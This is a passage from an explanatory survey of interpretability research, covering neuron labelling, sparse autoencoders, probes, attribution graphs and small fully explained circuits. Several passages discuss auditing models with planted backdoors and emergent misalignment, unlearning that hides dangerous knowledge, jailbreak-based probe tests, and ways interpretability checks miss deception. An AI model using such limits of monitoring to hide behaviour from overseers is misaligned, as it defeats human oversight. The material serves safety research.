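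Shone and Dunlap did their work in the Fellows programme at Anthropic, which competes with Goodfire in interpretability research. They examined three standard objections to studying neurons. The first is that a neuron is active for unrelated inputs, and they answered it by looking at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. An automated description of when their "John" neuron is active did not mention John.

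To read a neuron's output vector, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table that gives the effect of a small change in each input number on each output number. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages these tables over a large number of positions in text, so that each layer gets one matrix. Leaving out rescaling, a neuron's output vector $w_i$ then gets a score for every token:

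$$\text{scores} = U\,\bar{J}_\ell\,w_i$$

Here $\bar{J}_\ell$ is the average Jacobian for layer $\ell$, and $U$ is the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores. If the highest scores go to "John", "Johnny" and "Jon", researchers conclude that the neuron adds the name John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This claim differs from Cammarata's 90 per cent. A neuron can only add or subtract one fixed vector, so it could respond to ten unrelated kinds of text and still pass their test if that vector had a single meaning. The result also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the lens's average, and they built an improved version that mostly discards them. A lens that produces tokens may also miss a contribution that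 no word describes, such as a signal that only a later attention head uses.

The second objection is that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If that holds in larger models, researchers can compare neurons in different layers without first learning a translation between the layers.

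The third objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found this to be largely true, since they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In the Dallas example, neurons for Texas, state capitals and Austin might all support the answer. Someone could then read how the model reaches the answer, but could not erase the fact by removing one neuron.

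### Neurons as detectors and in audits

If neurons are as readable as these studies suggest, they should be useful for finding problems. In Shone and Dunlap's second post, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that most activated them, their automated descriptions and what the J-lens showed about their outputs. Shone and Dunlap then used these neurons to detect harmful text, without training on labelled examples.

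The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who has thousands of examples of a problem would therefore do better to train a classifier. Neurons are more promising for problems that nobody has collected examples of, which is usually the case with a new kind of deception. But someone still has to know what to look for to choose the neurons.

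They also worked about as well as trained methods for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Successful steering is stronger evidence than detection that the labels are right, because it shows that a neuron's output changes the model's behaviour. A neuron could be active whenever harmful text appears without affecting what the model does.

Shone and Dunlap then took fine-tuned models with deliberately introduced flaws and compared each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning. Some models had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs never mention it. The comparison helped an auditor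 find the hidden behaviours. It also showed that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining, so labels written for the original model can still be informative for the fine-tuned one.

The method requires a copy of the model without the flaw for comparison. A company that fine-tunes its own model has such a copy, but if the flaw developed during pretraining, none exists.

Measurements of single neurons have also been used to check whether a model has forgotten something. Developers use unlearning methods to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap studied public models that had been through such training and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In some cases, the mechanism resembled a backdoor. Looking at neurons helped distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge,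 which a test of the model's answers could not do because accuracy would fall in either case.

### A smaller share and a larger number

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model, so they cannot show how sparsity changes as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, 17 dense and 6 mixtures of experts, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for loss to rise by no more than Goodfire's 2.9 per cent.

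In all four families of dense models, the share of neurons needed fell with size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it went from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold:

$$36 \times \frac{21.5}{37.9} \approx 20$$

The number rose in the other families too, although more slowly than the number of parameters.

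| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise in neurons needed | Rise in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times | 100 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times | 23 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times | 7 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times | 4 times |

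Both sides can cite these numbers because they have different tasks in mind. The falling share can encourage someone who wants to catalogue what every neuron does. A neuron that matters on fewer tokens is probably more specialised and easier to describe, and AI agents can write the descriptions however many there are. The number of neurons needed per token matters more to someone who wants to follow how a model arrived at a single word. At one second per neuron, reading all the neurons the smallest Gemma model needs for one token would take about four hours, compared with about 80 hours for the largest.

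Most questions don't require reading all 286,000 neurons, which together keep the whole prediction almost unchanged, including grammar, style and the probabilities of unlikely words. A researcher who wants to know why the model said "Austin" can look for the much smaller set that affects that answer, as Arora and colleagues do. Proving that nothing else in the model contributed to the answer would be much harder, and the task grows with the number of neurons.

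The result also doesn't contradict Cammarata's main claim that the things a neuron responds to are related, despite its title. inneratom-ai counted how many neurons a model needs for each token, and a model could need a million even if every one of them had a simple meaning. inneratom-ai limits the conclusion to cleanness in the sense of sparsity, and plans a labelling study to test the 90 per cent estimate.

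The fixed limit on loss probably makes large models look better than they are. Suppose no model can get below a loss of 1.7, a small model has a loss of 3.0, and a large one has a loss of 2.0. A rise of 2.9 per cent uses up about 7 per cent of the small model's margin above 1.7, but 19 per cent of the large model's. The large model can therefore lose more of what it has learned and stay within the limit. If researchers required both models to keep the same fraction of that margin, the large model would have to keep more neurons, so the share of neurons kept would fall less with size and the number kept would rise faster.

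If the Gemma trend held for another hundredfold increase, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters would need nearly 6 million neurons per token, or about 12 per cent of its total. This estimate relies on only the smallest and largest models in one family, and nobody has measured whether the trend continues beyond them. Developers also tend to build models of that size as mixtures of experts, for which there is less evidence. inneratom-ai compared two Granite mixtures of experts and again found that the larger one needed more neurons, mostly because it had more layers.

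Mixtures of experts also make it harder to decide which neurons to count when calculating the share. Goodfire's model has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai counted this expert as well, it found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, more than twice the 7.8 per cent that Goodfire reported for the chosen experts. When inneratom-ai instead ranked all the active neurons together and kept the strongest, the model needed 12 per cent of them to stay within the same rise in loss. Even with this correction, the model needs only a small minority of its neurons at a time.

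The router can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to be about law, because researchers see it respond almost only to legal text. inneratom-ai tested this in two mixtures of experts by replacing the router's grouping of tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the text. The test did not include Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the effect there may be weaker.

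### Unusual texts and combinations of neurons

A description of a neuron can only be as good as the texts researchers use to find it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of text is crucial because people want interpretability for situations where models behave unexpectedly. Explaining a model's behaviour on familiar text is less useful, since a person can often predict it from the prompt alone. For example, people learn little from seeing that a neuron for the Titanic is active in an article about the Titanic. The essay proposes testing whether people learn more about the model's behaviour from the explanation than from reading the prompt.

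It suggests several kinds of text for which the descriptions could fail. One is a randomly generated environment whose rules a model can learn only from observations in the prompt. Training could not have produced a neuron for those rules, so the model has to represent them with neurons that normally do something else. A label such as "lists of numbers" might be correct but omit the rule the model has worked out. Others are gibberish, strange tokens that make models behave erratically, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and the instructions and constitutions that developers emphasise in training.

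Goodfire's agents went beyond ordinary data in one respect, by writing texts that activated neurons more strongly than any natural text. But the agents wrote these texts from the descriptions, so they were testing situations that the descriptions already covered. Goodfire could answer testingthewaters better by having someone else choose the texts, then predicting the activations before seeing them. In Shone and Dunlap's audits, neurons helped find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model, which gives some reason to expect neurons to remain informative in unusual cases.

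Even with perfect labels for single neurons, we wouldn't know what the neurons do together. Twenty neurons that are each on or off can form more than a million combinations, and some may have effects that can't be predicted from the separate labels. In an interview about the essay, Cammarata accepted that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and said his news was not a full solution.

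Goodfire's other research suggests that they do matter. The Cognitive Revolution describes work on image models in which a rabbit corresponds to a small group of dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. When a wolf walks, activity in the group follows its movement. Balsam thinks the MLP is already fairly tractable, but he expects researchers to need one method to find such groups in the residual stream and another to split attention weights into simpler pieces.

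Because of this division, readable neurons don't rule out superposition. Every neuron in the MLP could have a clear meaning while the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, still represents many concepts in overlapping directions. Linsefors expects roughly this arrangement. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out.

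Several researchers thought the essay promised too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the leading models work inside.

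Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right. Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles in an open model that have one main job a person can name. Someone could know the main job of nearly every neuron and still not know how a model plans an attack on a computer network, just as knowing what each employee does would not explain why a company made a particular decision.

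## Experiments with learned features in frontier models

Cammarata returned to studying single neurons, whereas much of the field since 2023 had trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find better units than neurons. Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to models as large as GPT-4, so this work offers evidence on whether present methods work on commercial systems.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

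A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations from one place in a model, such as the neurons of an MLP, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used, an encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder then adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

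Here $x$ is the original list of activations, $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction, which always has length 1. Training adjusts $e_i$, $c_i$, $d_i$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

over billions of examples. The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

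Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and $b$ is zero. The autoencoder could reconstruct the pair exactly using a separate feature for each neuron, with activations of 3 and 4 and a penalty of $7\lambda$. If its list contains the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, it could also reconstruct the pair exactly using that feature alone, with an activation of 5 and a penalty of $5\lambda$. Because this penalty is lower, training will tend to put that direction on the list if the two neurons are often active in this ratio.

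The penalty also causes some reconstruction error. With the single feature, the total loss is $(5 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 5 - \lambda/2$, so the reconstruction is slightly too small.

Nothing in the training refers to human concepts. People or other AI systems have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

### One feature, from activation to label

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features, and looked most closely at the one with 4,096. One of its features seemed to respond to Arabic script. Arabic-script tokens were 0.13 per cent of the training data but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98 per cent when the feature's activation was above 5, and 25 per cent when it was barely active.

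The feature also missed some Arabic text. It was inactive on several examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), but a different Arabic feature was active there.

To test whether the model used the feature, the researchers set its activity to zero, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held the feature at its highest value, the model generated text that matched the feature's label. No single neuron was equivalent to the feature, and the one with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. In a second transformer, trained from a different random starting point, they found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first.

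The researchers had picked this feature because it was easy to check. To judge more typical features, one researcher scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored zero, meaning the scorer could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

The team had first tried to avoid the problem by training networks without superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A small example explains why. Imagine four equally likely situations, each followed by a different token, and a model with one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on in just one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and has to guess among three in the other situations. If the neuron is on in two unrelated situations, the model always guesses between two:

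$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

Training tends to produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, because they give a lower loss than monosemantic ones. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture cannot make language models fully monosemantic, and that researchers should separate the concepts after training.

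Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* presented the result as evidence that there are better units of analysis than individual neurons. In May 2024, seven months after this work on 512 neurons, Anthropic reported that it had extracted a large number of interpretable features from its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and that some of them seemed relevant to safety. Many researchers hoped that a little more work would make models "super interpretable and easy to play with", as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind later put it.

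### What the reconstruction loses

In the one-layer model, replacing the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79 per cent of the improvement in loss that the MLP provides, and the largest autoencoder preserved 94.5 per cent. The results look worse for large models when the loss is expressed as training compute. According to *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 with an autoencoder's reconstructions inserted predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent as much compute. This is at the favourable end of Bushnaq's estimate from the same year.

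A longer list of features reduces the error, but perhaps not to zero. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* measured the share of variation in activations that autoencoders of different sizes left unexplained in one layer of Gemma 9B, an open Google model. The fitted curve, for an autoencoder with $W$ features, is

$$\text{unexplained share} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

This gives about 31 per cent for 16,000 features and 22 per cent for a million. If the trend continues, no number of features would bring the figure below 18.6 per cent. A different autoencoder design might have a lower limit, so the curve is evidence only against relying on size alone.

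Even an accurate reconstruction may use the wrong features. In the example with two neurons, separate features for each neuron reconstruct the activations perfectly, even if the model's concept lies along the diagonal. Researchers can't check for this directly in a language model, because nobody has a list of its true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* therefore used artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. Features may be harder or easier to recover from artificial data than from a real model's activations, but the result shows that a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the features are correct.

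### Features that split and features with holes

The features an autoencoder finds depend on how many it is set up to learn. In the one-layer model, an autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. An autoencoder with 4,096 features had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a small autoencoder merges related features into broader ones, and that a larger one describes the same things in more detail.

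Feature splitting is a problem when the concept someone wants lies between two levels of detail. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes with the word "during". They looked for a feature active in all twelve, as a general feature for saying "during" would be, and found none. The features became more specialised as the researchers increased the number of features.

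A specialised feature can also activate in place of a more general one, which researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for American cities can fail to activate for New York and Los Angeles because they have their own features. This is a serious problem for monitoring, because a feature that is active in nearly every example of deception might be inactive for one kind of deception that has its own feature, and the general feature's label would not show this exception.

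Barez and colleagues also list duplicate features and features that change with the random seed among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. The Arabic feature shows that some features do reappear. But if others appear in one training run and not in the next, the features found in a single run cannot be a complete list of what the model represents.

Smith and colleagues point out that averages can hide poor features. In their extreme example, most features stand for particular pairs of words and are easy to label, while a small group that nobody can interpret does all the reconstruction. A random sample of features would make this autoencoder look excellent. They recommend weighting each feature by how often it is active.

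### The comparison with simple probes

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to make models transparent, they should already do some useful task better than existing tools. In 2025 they published a test on Gemma 2 9B, using the task of recognising prompts where the user intends harm.

The competing method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. The researchers trained on about 4,000 prompts. Some included jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Others contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as the number of words in the request. Another 3,850 prompts came from different collections and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training set.

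On these new prompts, probes restricted to a few meaningful autoencoder features did worse than probes that could use every activation. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe that can use every activation may learn accidental patterns in its examples, and a restricted probe should have less opportunity to do so.

| Method | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
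| Linear probe on the activations | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| Probe on one autoencoder feature | Could not fit the training examples | Worse than the linear probe |
| Probe on about 20 features | Almost perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

The linear probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

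Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.039 to 0.048 on new ones. The reconstruction had therefore lost information about harmful intent that mattered mostly in unfamiliar situations, which helps to explain the failure. The researchers could not say why a few features were not enough to capture the concept. The autoencoder may have learned it badly, or "harmful intent" may be a mixture of many things that the model does not represent as one concept.

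The autoencoder did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the harmful from the harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences, which probably improved the linear probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared the methods on many more datasets and found that adding autoencoders to simple methods gave no consistent improvement, and that simple methods could also find flaws in the data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers describe repeatedly getting promising results for autoencoders that disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare them with.

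These tests favour probes by supplying labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown flaw does not have. Smith and colleagues still recommend autoencoders for exploring unexplained behaviour, though their team moved most of its effort elsewhere.

### Tracing a computation through features

A list of active features shows what a model represents, but not how it computes some features from others. To study these computations, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that takes the residual stream before an MLP as input and predicts the MLP's output. In their cross-layer version, a feature in one layer can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The resulting replacement model consists of labelled features and the original attention heads.

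With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original model half of the time. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excludes the most predictable words.

Small errors accumulate from layer to layer, so for any single prompt the researchers use a corrected version. They copy the attention patterns from the original model, and add to each layer whatever the features got wrong. The corrected model now gives exactly the original output on that prompt. An attribution graph is a map of its computation. The nodes are tokens, active features, possible outputs and error nodes, which stand for the corrections. An arrow from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the strength

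$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. The total input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming arrows. If a feature for Texas receives 2 from a feature for Dallas, 0.5 from one for states and 1.5 from error nodes, its total is 4, and more than a third of that has no explanation.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program removes the least influential nodes, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and about 80 per cent of the explained behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

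*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. On the Dallas sentence, the graph showed both the two-step route through Texas to Austin and a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the ones for saying a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a version of the sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas step is real, because someone who had misread the features would have had little reason to predict that answer.

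Other graphs showed steps that could not have been inferred from the output. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for words that could end the second line, such as "rabbit", were active before it began that line, and changing those features changed how the line ended. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own assessment, and the prompts were not a random sample of what people ask. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open models, so other researchers can now check how often it works.

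### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, for a program that searches for passwords. The model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out how the model had recognised the request. The transcoder's training data contained little text of this kind, which is often the kind an auditor would want to examine.

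The graphs also take attention patterns as given. When the model correctly picked option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature that is active after the letter B. It did not show how the model selected 1945, because that selection happened in the attention patterns. In July 2025 Anthropic described a method that partly addresses this gap by explaining attention patterns through pairs of features and adding these explanations to the graphs.

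A replacement can also produce the right activations through the wrong computation. To test for this, the researchers made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. On a question about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a long chain of Copenhagen features activating one another. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to a single step. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents how the original model reaches the answer if that model does work through the chain.

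Finally, the labels may be wrong. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the size of the answer along one path and worked out its last digit along another. Addition allows an unusually strict check of the labels, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature is active. Before running them, the researchers had made many labelling mistakes. For example, they thought a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 covered every sum ending in 5. They expect worse mistakes in areas such as refusal, where there may be dozens of similar features and no complete set of examples to test.

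### Comparing a result with random networks

An explanation can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues, who compared interpretability with the brain scan of a dead salmon, propose a statistical test for this. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ copies with random weights, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

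A small $p$ means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to get below the usual 0.05 threshold.

They tried the test on linear probes for BERT, a language model from 2018, with 100 random copies. Probes on every trained layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but the results for each layer were statistically indistinguishable from those for the random copies. Random layers still produce different numbers for "terrible" and "wonderful", so a probe can learn to tell them apart. The probes detected information that was already in the words, so their accuracy was not evidence of what BERT computes.

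The test can also confirm a finding. Probes on Pythia-160m, another small model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token lists alone, before any layer was applied, accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. With random layers, this fell to 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained model's last layers did clearly better, so the model learned some geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

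The evidence on sparse autoencoders is mixed. Bricken and colleagues ran a control of this kind in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model and training an autoencoder on the result. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to a single token, and the researchers could not interpret the rest. But Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random transformers. A label such as "active on the word 'nature'" can be correct in both trained and random networks, so researchers need to show that a feature affects the output in the way its label suggests. The California swap does this, and a random network would not have answered "Austin" in the first place.

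Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of a trained network may all pass it. In their simplest example, two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. A circuit with only A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, as does one with only B. The two circuits are the same size, so researchers cannot choose between them by preferring the smaller one. They can tell the explanations apart by switching on B while the input is off. The output comes on, which the explanation with only A cannot account for. The Dallas sentence, with its two-step route and its shortcut, may be a similar case. When experiments cannot separate the candidates, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all the explanations that fit, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of only the one their method found.

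### From a small model to a commercial one

*Circuit Tracing* allows a rough comparison of two models of different sizes. For the 18-layer model, the best transcoder had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on each token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the larger model, the best transcoder had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on each token, and an error of 21.7 per cent. Haiku's features were often richer and more abstract, but the error was almost twice as high despite there being three times as many features. Two models do not establish a trend, and an even larger transcoder would probably have done better on Haiku. But Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight model at the time, so the company's largest models would presumably have needed even more features.

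Anthropic still used sparse autoencoders in 2026 to investigate worrying behaviour, but the number of feature activations to read grows with the length of the text. Der, Kamath and Thompson, in the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, say that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. They tried averaging the residual stream over each whole turn before training the autoencoder. In one example, a model had given a wrong answer to a number puzzle. The strongest ordinary features were about arithmetic and digits, while the strongest feature from the autoencoder trained on averages was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

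An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77 per cent of the time. But when the judge had to pick the right turn from ten using only the features, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time with averaged features and 95 per cent with ordinary ones. Averaging makes a conversation quicker to read by discarding detail, and that detail could include signs of deception.

Researchers can therefore apply these methods to a frontier model and expect to find millions of features, many with sensible labels, and convincing traces of some computations. None of the results is evidence that the unexplained remainder disappears as models grow. To rule out a hidden flaw, an auditor would need that remainder to be small on unusual inputs, but nearly everything was unexplained on the scrambled request given to Haiku.

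## Small networks explained in full and networks designed to be read

Researchers who trace a computation in a commercial model must leave much of it unexplained. Others choose a problem small enough that they can check the whole explanation, either by studying one behaviour in a small model or by building a network that is easier to follow. They learn less about the largest systems this way, but they can find out whether a complete explanation is possible.

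### Choosing the right name

The best-known early attempt concerned GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested the model on 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

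A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that do roughly this:

1. Duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and add a signal to the stream that this name has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) work at the last word, "to". They read that signal and change the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
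3. Name mover heads also work at "to". They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

To find these heads, the researchers ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a copy of the sentence with three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect only one chosen part of the model. If the right name's lead over the wrong one fell sharply, the head had been passing information about the names to that part. They also tested whether the name movers copy names in general. When they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

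The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Two of these heads, called negative heads, lower the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues guess that this keeps the model from being overconfident, because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The circuit leaves out the MLPs, which contain all of the model's neurons. Switching off any one MLP after the first did little harm, but switching off all of these later MLPs together destroyed the model's ability to do the task, so they must contribute something that the explanation doesn't cover. The researchers also preserved each sentence's grammar when they switched heads off, so the circuit explains how the model chooses between names more than how it predicts that a name should come next. They tested whether the circuit was sufficient, complete and free of unnecessary parts, and it failed the hardest of these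 tests.

### When other parts take over

The circuit includes a class of heads called backup name movers, which do almost nothing in normal use but start copying names when researchers switch off the regular name movers. Researchers who remove a part to see what it does may therefore be studying a circuit that the intact model doesn't use.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers and found that another layer often made up for the loss, an example of self-repair. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a model during training and so would encourage backups to develop.

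Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They started from a head's direct effect, the amount it adds straight to the score of the correct next token. If nothing else in the model changed when the head was removed, the score would fall by that amount. Self-repair is the difference:

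$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

In the paper's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Ablation alone would make the head seem less than half as important as it is.

Some of this repair happens without any backup part. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15. Removing the head takes away 0.5, but the smaller divisor raises the rest by 2 per cent:

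$$14.5 \times 1.02 = 14.79$$

The score has fallen by about 0.2 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30 per cent of self-repair. Negative heads also contribute, because they have less to cancel once another head is removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39 per cent of the self-repair in the name circuit to its two negative heads.

Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for a single head, and that the model sometimes did better after the ablation than before. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by assuming that it always restores the same share of the lost performance. They can remove the backups together with the main part only if they know which parts are backups. Testing every group of three heads in GPT-2 small would take almost half a million experiments, and larger models have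 many more heads. So an auditor who switches off a suspected deception circuit and sees no change can't conclude that the model wasn't using it.

### Holding most weights at zero

Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit in a model whose parts were nearly all connected to one another. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers similar to GPT-2, but with far fewer connections, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. All the weights could be nonzero at first, and the team gradually lowered the number allowed until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept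 over many channels.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest set of parts that could reach a loss of 0.15 while every other part stayed frozen at its average output. That loss corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. They averaged over all kinds of training text, which makes the test stricter than the one Wang and colleagues used. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing just the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

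The simplest example is closing a string. Python accepts text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`.

1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. Much later, an attention head at the last position uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark.
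3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from that position. A positive value makes the model close the string with a double mark, and a negative value makes it use a single one.

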